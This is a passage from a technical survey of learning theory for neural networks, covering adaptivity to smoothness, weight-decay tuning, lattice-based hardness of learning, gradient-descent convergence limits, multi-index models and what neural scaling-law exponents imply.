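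Zhang and Wang prove that such a network comes close to the minimax rate for Besov classes with s > d/p + 1, for any sufficiently large number of subnetworks. Only the strength of the weight decay needs tuning. How close it comes depends on depth. For d = 1, p = 1 and s = 3, the minimax rate is n^(−0.86), and their theorem gives:

| Hidden layers L | Rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | n^(−0.32) |
| 9 | n^(−0.71) |
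| 49 | n^(−0.83) |

The bound also has a term that shrinks with the depth L but not with n, and that becomes negligible when L is of order log n. Yang and Zhou object that the theorem doesn't show how to choose the weight decay.

In experiments on one-dimensional functions with uneven smoothness, parallel networks did almost as well as wavelets and trend filtering, two classical methods that adapt to local roughness. An ordinary fully connected network behaved more like a smoothing spline, which smooths by the same amount everywhere. Zhang and Wang don't know whether their theorem extends to ordinary networks, and these experiments suggest it may not. Yang and Zhou get nearly optimal rates for deep networks with limited weights, even when the networks are over-parameterized.

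Bayesian methods can also adapt to unknown smoothness through the prior. *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024) puts a heavy-tailed prior on every weight, which lets a few weights be large while the rest stay tiny. The resulting posterior adapts to the smoothness and to the intrinsic dimension of the data for any width of order n^a with a > 1/2, without a search over architectures or sparsity patterns.

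Agapiou and colleagues show how much the tails matter, using priors with density proportional to exp(−|t|^p/p), where p = 2 is Gaussian and smaller p means heavier tails. In a simpler model with one input, where the true smoothness is 1 but the prior is set for 3, the squared error falls like n^(−0.29) for p = 2, n^(−0.40) for p = 1 and n^(−0.63) for p = 0.1. The optimal rate is n^(−0.67). For shallow ReLU networks with far more neurons than necessary, letting p shrink towards zero as n grows gives adaptation to every smoothness up to 2. They also note that the output of a random Gaussian network of depth L has tails like those of p = 2/L, so depth may supply heavy tails on its own.

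The error bound in *Deep lifts* (2026) holds for every network that fits inside the chosen architecture and reproduces the function behind the data, so the smallest such network, rather than the full architecture, determines the rate. Choosing too large an architecture therefore increases the bound relatively little.

### When the penalty or the class is wrong

In the objective of E and colleagues, adding a normalized neuron with a tiny weight t improves the fit by t times the average product of the neuron's output and the residuals, and increases the penalty by λt. Its weight therefore stays at zero unless the absolute value of that average product exceeds λ.

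**A penalty that is too small** lets the network use neurons to fit noise. By the Rademacher argument, the average product of variance-1 noise with a neuron can be up to about 0.0065 at d = 100 and n = 10^6, and λ_n is twice that. The guarantee can worsen very quickly when λ is below the right value. In Yang and Zhou's proof for the variation space at d = 10, halving λ raises the estimation part of the bound about a hundredfold, because the proof then allows for path norms about 200 times larger. The bound may be too pessimistic. The unpenalized networks on MNIST did well, but those labels contain little noise to fit.

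A penalty λ that is too large keeps useful neurons off and shrinks the predictions. For a Barron function, this is a milder mistake than setting λ too small, since the error it adds is of order λ‖f₀‖_B and doubling λ at most doubles it. It makes sense to start with a large λ, lower it in steps and keep the value with the lowest error on a held-out set. This requires training wide networks over a range of λ instead of searching a grid of widths W and depths L.

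**A target outside the Barron space** has no finite Barron norm, so the bound of E and colleagues is infinite. In practice, penalizing the path norm works better for such targets than fixing a limit on it. For a Lipschitz function with d = 10 and a million samples, the squared approximation error can be of order 1 if the path norm is limited to 1, as in the last row of the table for wide shallow networks. With a penalty using that row's λ, the path norm can grow to about 150, where the approximation error and the penalty add up to about 0.2. The minimax error for such functions is about 0.1.

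Jumps are harder to handle. Zhang and Wang's condition s > d/p + 1 excludes them, although a jump in one dimension has Besov smoothness 1 in L¹. Two ReLU neurons can approximate a jump arbitrarily closely, but their weights must grow without limit as the error shrinks, and weight decay penalizes large weights.

Shallow networks approximate some functions just outside the variation space at the same rate as functions inside it. DeVore and colleagues show this for weighted variation spaces, which are strictly larger than the ordinary one. If the weighted norm is the penalty when fitting data, at least one solution is still a shallow ReLU network.

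## Whether training finds the networks that the theory promises

Nearly every sample-size rule so far applies to the network that best fits the data, which gradient descent may not find. Barron pointed out in 1993 that nobody had an algorithm that provably finds accurate networks for his class in time polynomial in d. His theorem removes the curse of dimensionality from the size of the network, but not from the computation needed to find it.

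Barron's greedy construction makes the search for weights easier by adding one neuron at a time. For d = 100 and W = 27, it replaces one joint search over 2,755 parameters with 27 searches over about 102 each. But even one of these smaller searches is hard, since trying ten values for each of the 100 incoming weights and the bias would take 10^101 evaluations.

Gradient methods may not help with this search. Suppose the target is f(x) = cos(2πγ w·x), with frequency γ, an unknown unit vector w and standard Gaussian inputs. For a ReLU neuron whose weight vector makes an angle θ with w, the average product of neuron and target contains the factor exp(−2π²γ² sin²θ). In d = 10 dimensions with γ = 2√d ≈ 6.3, this factor is 0.00004 at 6.5 degrees. Only about one random direction in a billion lies that close to w or −w, and everywhere else the error surface is practically flat.

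### Targets that no fast method can learn

*On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (Song, Zadik and Bruna, 2021) gives strong evidence that no algorithm finds w in polynomial time once γ ≥ 2√d. The result assumes that an adversary may change each output by up to β, where β can shrink like any fixed power of 1/d. Under that assumption, any polynomial-time method that predicts even slightly better than a constant would give a fast quantum algorithm for approximating the length of the shortest vector in a lattice. Cryptographers believe that no such algorithm exists, and the security of some encryption systems depends on their being right.

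The obstacle is computation, since the data contain enough information to learn the function. Song and colleagues show that an exhaustive search learns it from about d·log(γ/β) samples. For d = 100, γ = 20 and β = 0.01, that is about 760 samples, ignoring constants, but the running time is of order e^760. By Barron's theory, a polynomial number of samples is also enough for the least-squares network on a bounded domain, because the function is a single wave with C_f = 2πγ, or about 126.

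If the noise is below about exp(−d³), a method based on lattice reduction recovers w from only d + 1 samples in polynomial time. But for d = 10 that threshold is about e^(−1000), smaller than any positive number in the standard 64-bit floating-point format.

Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, carried the result over to shallow ReLU networks and to ordinary Gaussian noise. They replace the cosine with a triangle wave, which a ReLU network can match exactly on any bounded interval. With Gaussian inputs, γ w·x covers a range of order √(d log d), and each period needs two kinks. The result therefore holds for any width that grows faster than √(d log d), which is about 21 at d = 100. They also review what earlier work had settled:

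| Target, with Gaussian inputs | Noise | Polynomial-time learning |
|---|---|---|
| one ordinary neuron | small | possible |
| cosine neuron, γ ≥ 2√d | below about exp(−d³) | possible |
| cosine neuron, γ ≥ 2√d | a power of 1/d, adversarial | impossible if the lattice problem is hard |
| shallow ReLU network, W above √(d log d) | a power of 1/d, Gaussian | impossible if the lattice problem is hard |
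| ReLU network with two hidden layers | none | impossible under a related assumption |

These results rule out a method that works for every network of the given size. Many particular networks may still be easy to learn, and the known positive results mostly assume something about the weights, such as that the weight vectors are linearly independent.

In November 2026 Anthropic reported a new quantum attack on some lattice problems, but the lattice assumption still stands. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the attack exploits the algebraic structure of special lattices. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on the mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, the kind the hardness proofs above rely on.

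### How slowly gradient descent can converge

Wojtowytsch and E (2020), in *Can Shallow Neural Networks Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, looked at gradient descent itself. They write a shallow network as an average over its W neurons and let every neuron move downhill continuously, which is the limit of very small training steps. This is the **mean-field** setting, and it includes infinitely wide networks. They proved that for some Lipschitz target the squared error cannot fall faster than t^(−4/(d−2)), where t is the training time. The argument goes as follows:

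1. Let N(t) be the average of a² + ‖b‖² + c² over the neurons. The error falls at a rate equal to the neurons' average squared speed. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, √N(t) is at most √N(0) + √(t·R(0)), where R(0) is the initial error. So N(t) grows at most in proportion to t.
2. The network's Barron norm is at most a constant times N(t), so it also grows at most in proportion to t.
3. Some Lipschitz function cannot be approximated by functions of Barron norm κ with an L² error that falls faster than κ^(−2/(d−2)).
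4. Putting κ = t and squaring gives the result.

The width and the number of samples appear nowhere in the argument, so neither a wider network nor more data removes the limit.

Na and Yang (2025), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization*, extended this to smoother targets. If f has r continuous derivatives and r < d/2, the limit becomes t^(−4r/(d−2r)). At d = 100 it means:

| Derivatives r | Fastest guaranteed decay | Extra training time for a tenth of the error |
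|---|---|---|
| 1 | t^(−0.04) | 10^24 times |
| 2 | t^(−0.08) | 10^12 times |
| 10 | t^(−0.5) | 100 times |
| 25 | t^(−2) | 3 times |

A steeper activation function weakens the limit slightly. With ReLU² and r = 2, the exponent is 0.125 and the factor in the last column is 10^8. All these bounds apply to the worst target in the class, and they hold at some arbitrarily late times but not necessarily at all times.

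The slow targets lie outside the Barron space, and Wojtowytsch and E checked whether training works better on Barron targets. They trained networks of 1,500 neurons on 20,000 noiseless samples from [−1,1]^d. One target was ‖x − a‖ − ‖x + a‖, which is a Barron function. The other was a difference of two maxima over the coordinates, which is Lipschitz but not Barron. They scaled both to have about the same variance.

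For the Barron target, the error fell at least as fast as about t^(−1.5), and the curves for different dimensions nearly coincided. For the other target, the error fell more slowly as d grew. With only 4,000 samples and d = 250, the training error on the other target dropped quickly while the error on new inputs rose.

The difference of distances is an easy example, so it does not show that gradient descent learns every Barron function quickly. It spreads its weight evenly over all directions, and even a random initial network has neurons close to every useful one. The cosine neuron also has a moderate Barron norm, but all of its weight lies along one direction, and the lattice results apply to it.

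### Accuracy at every point

A different gap remains even with unlimited computing power. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, consider all functions that ReLU networks with P nonzero weights can approximate to within P^(−α) at every point of the cube. They study how many noise-free samples any method needs to find such an approximation if it can choose where to sample.

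If the networks may have two or more hidden layers, reaching an error of ε at every point takes at least about ε^(−d) samples, however large α is. For networks with exactly two hidden layers, bounded weights, α = 1 and d = 10, Grohs and Voigtlaender's formula gives an error of order n^(−1/20) from n samples. Cutting the error by a factor of ten then takes ten times as many weights but 10^20 times as many samples. For polynomials, n samples are about as good as n coefficients, so there is no such gap. Grohs and Voigtlaender add that weight decay doesn't close the gap for networks.

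Learning a small network to high accuracy at every point can require a huge number of samples, because a small network can make a very narrow spike. Its slope can grow exponentially with depth, so a spike of height ε fits into a cube of side ε divided by the largest slope. A method that takes no sample in that cube cannot detect the spike, and the number of such cubes grows exponentially with the input dimension d. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) gives explicit numbers. For d = 15, weights of size at most 2, six hidden layers and a width of up to 45, an error of at most 1/1024 at every point requires about 10^160 samples.

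These spikes barely affect the mean squared error, because they fill almost no volume. Grohs and Voigtlaender show that some method reaches an L² error of order n^(−1/(2+2/α)), which is close to n^(−1/2) for large α. If the depth may grow without limit, no method does better than n^(−1/2). This gap is milder, but it still rules out very fast convergence when all we know about f is that networks approximate it well. The 2025 paper *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* extends the result to networks that map functions to functions.

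Even in one dimension, a trained network can have a small average error but a large error at some points. Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 samples of log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x). Its average absolute error was 0.0028 and its largest error was 0.19, almost 70 times as much. The Barron and Besov rates in this reference are for the mean squared error, so they don't bound the largest error.

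### Targets that depend on a few directions

There are two standard accounts of why gradient descent works. In the first, the network is so wide that its weights hardly move, and it behaves like a kernel method. Suh and Cheng note that this account leaves out feature learning, which gives networks their advantage on Barron functions. The second, the mean-field account, includes feature learning, but *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) points out that it gives no quantitative guarantee for networks of finite width. For targets with more than one ReLU neuron, according to *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026), the proofs either assume that training starts close to the solution or require exponential width.

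Sharper results exist for **multi-index models**, f(x) = g(w₁·x, …, w_M·x), with Gaussian inputs and a number of directions M much smaller than the input dimension d. When there is only one direction, f(x) = g(w·x), the **information exponent** ℓ is the lowest positive degree at which the Hermite expansion of g has a nonzero coefficient. The Hermite polynomials of degrees 1, 2 and 3 are t, t² − 1 and t³ − 3t.

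The exponent ℓ sets the strength of the signal at the start of training. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves that if the network's directions overlap with the hidden ones by ρ, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is at most of order ρ^(ℓ−1). Random directions in 100 dimensions overlap by about 0.1, so the signal is at most about 0.1 for ℓ = 2 and 0.001 for ℓ = 4, and the noise from the samples must be smaller than that.

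*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) summarizes the resulting lower bound. Methods that use the outputs only through averages of Y times a function of X need at least about d^max(1, ℓ/2) samples. Plain gradient descent on the squared error is one of these methods if each step uses fresh samples.

| ℓ | Example of g(t) | Samples needed | At d = 100, without constants |
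|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ(t) | d | 100 |
| 2 | \|t\| | d | 100 |
| 3 | t³ − 3t | d^1.5 | 1,000 |
| 4 | t⁴ − 6t² + 3 | d² | 10,000 |

Transforming the outputs first often helps. For g(t) = t³ − 3t, the average of g(t)²·(t² − 1) is 36, so the squared outputs have exponent 2 and the lower bound drops from d^1.5 to d. Gradient descent can do something similar by itself. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) restates the known result that using each sample twice in a row amounts to such a transformation. For even functions g, no transformation gives an exponent below 2, but the paper finds that training on all the data at every step still reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of log d.

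The generative exponent is the lowest exponent that any transformation can reach. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) observes that it is 2 in the vast majority of interesting cases, with larger values mostly in fine-tuned examples. So a number of samples proportional to d is often enough to find the directions. The cosine neuron also has exponent 2, but the sample counts above don't apply to it at γ = 2√d, because they treat the coefficient of degree 2 as a constant, and here it is of order d·e^(−79d).

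The newest upper bounds come close to these counts:

- When ℓ ≤ 2, a simplified model of layer-by-layer training in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) finds the hidden directions from a number of samples proportional to d.
- *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) proves a count of κ²·d^(1+2√(log κ/log d)) for shallow networks trained by gradient descent, up to logarithms, where κ describes how well conditioned the problem is. The exponent tends to 1, but slowly. For κ = 2 and d = 100 the count is about 14,000.
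- *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) studies gradient descent with added random noise and obtains a squared error of order dM/n, the best possible. With five directions, d = 100 and a million samples, that is 0.0005.

These theorems require much wider networks than the statistical rules do. In the second result, the error contains the terms 1/√W and 1/√n, so the width W must be about as large as the number of samples n before it stops limiting the error. For a million samples at d = 100, that means about a million neurons, while the rules for the least-squares network gave between 27 and 903. Part of the extra width helps training find a good network, because with more random starting neurons, it is more likely that some point in a useful direction.

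The third result achieves its optimal rate only with noise of strength at most about 1/n, and with so little noise the method may take more than e^n steps to leave a local minimum. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) shows that noise can help in other ways. Noisy gradient descent finds a single hidden direction if one averages all the weight vectors along the way, although each vector moves almost at random over the sphere and does not show the direction by itself.

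### What learning curves can tell

Since the theorems leave so much open, one can also train networks on growing samples, plot the error against n on logarithmic axes and read off the slope. If the squared error falls like n^(−β) and the data are noisy, the Besov rate gives

s/d = β / (2(1 − β)).

Without noise, n samples of a Hölder function of smoothness s allow a squared error of order n^(−2s/d), and then s/d = β/2.

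Zhang and colleagues did this for the sum of squares, with the two-hidden-layer networks described earlier. They held d fixed, increased the number of samples and kept the weights with the lowest validation error. The test error fell like n^(−0.8) with early stopping alone and like n^(−1.0) with a penalty on the weights, whereas the Barron bound they used gives n^(−0.5). When the fully connected network started from the smaller network's solution, gradient descent lowered its training error below the smaller network's, but the resulting function was a worse approximation of the target.

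In 2019, Stefano Spigler, Mario Geiger and Matthieu Wyart measured β ≈ 0.4 for kernel methods on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10. The networks that Nakada and Imaizumi trained on 100 to 500 MNIST images gave 0.20.

Researchers have fitted the same kind of curve to language models, where such fits go by the name of **neural scaling laws**. The loss there is the average surprise at the next word, and its excess over the lowest possible value behaves like a squared error when it is small. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found an exponent of 0.095 in the amount of text in 2020. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models in 2022 and fitted

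loss = 1.69 + 406/P^0.34 + 411/n^0.28,

with P parameters and n tokens (words or pieces of words). In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from the published plots, fitted the same formula again and got 0.37 for the exponent of n. The implied ratios are:

| Data | Method | β | s/d if noisy | s/d if noiseless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sum of squares | network, early stopping | 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 |
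| sum of squares | network, weight penalty | 1.0 | infinite | 0.5 |
| MNIST | kernel | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| MNIST, up to 500 images | network | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | kernel | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| text | Kaplan's fit | 0.095 | 0.05 | – |
| text | Hoffmann's fit | 0.28 | 0.19 | – |
| text | Besiroglu's refit | 0.37 | 0.29 | – |

The sum of squares has derivatives of every order, so none of its finite ratios describes it. Because the samples had no noise, the relevant values are 0.4 and 0.5, which mostly reflect what the training could do. For text, the first two exponents differ by a factor of three, largely because Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law without a floor. Subtracting a floor of 1.69 from the loss makes the remaining curve much steeper.

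Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan argued in 2020 that the loss should fall like P^(−4/d*), where d* is the intrinsic dimension of the data. This is the Besov approximation rate P^(−2s/d) with s = 2 and d* in place of d. As a consistency check, Hoffmann's exponents for P and n should imply similar values of d*. His exponent of 0.34 for P gives d* ≈ 12 and his exponent for n gives d* ≈ 10, but the refit of the same experiments gives about 11 and 7, which agree less well.

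Even a precisely measured slope would not identify the class. The Barron rate n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)) is exactly the Besov rate for s = (d+3)/2, so at d = 100 a function with a single planar kink and a function with 51.5 derivatives can have the same guaranteed slope. The rates also describe the worst function in a class, and a particular target may be much easier. A slope below 1/2 doesn't rule out a Barron function, since the network may not reach the rate.

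Logarithmic factors also distort the slope. Between 10^4 and 10^6 samples, (log n)² grows by a factor of 2.25, so an error of n^(−0.8)·(log n)² appears to shrink like n^(−0.62).

Finally, large language models see most of their text only once, so more data also means more training steps. A curve that seems to reflect smoothness may therefore reflect the speed of gradient descent instead. Wojtowytsch and E's limit on that speed, for a Lipschitz target outside the Barron space, is t^(−4/(d−2)). At d = 16 the exponent is −0.29, almost exactly Hoffmann's for text. The slope alone cannot show which natural high-dimensional tasks have small Barron norms, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists as an open question.
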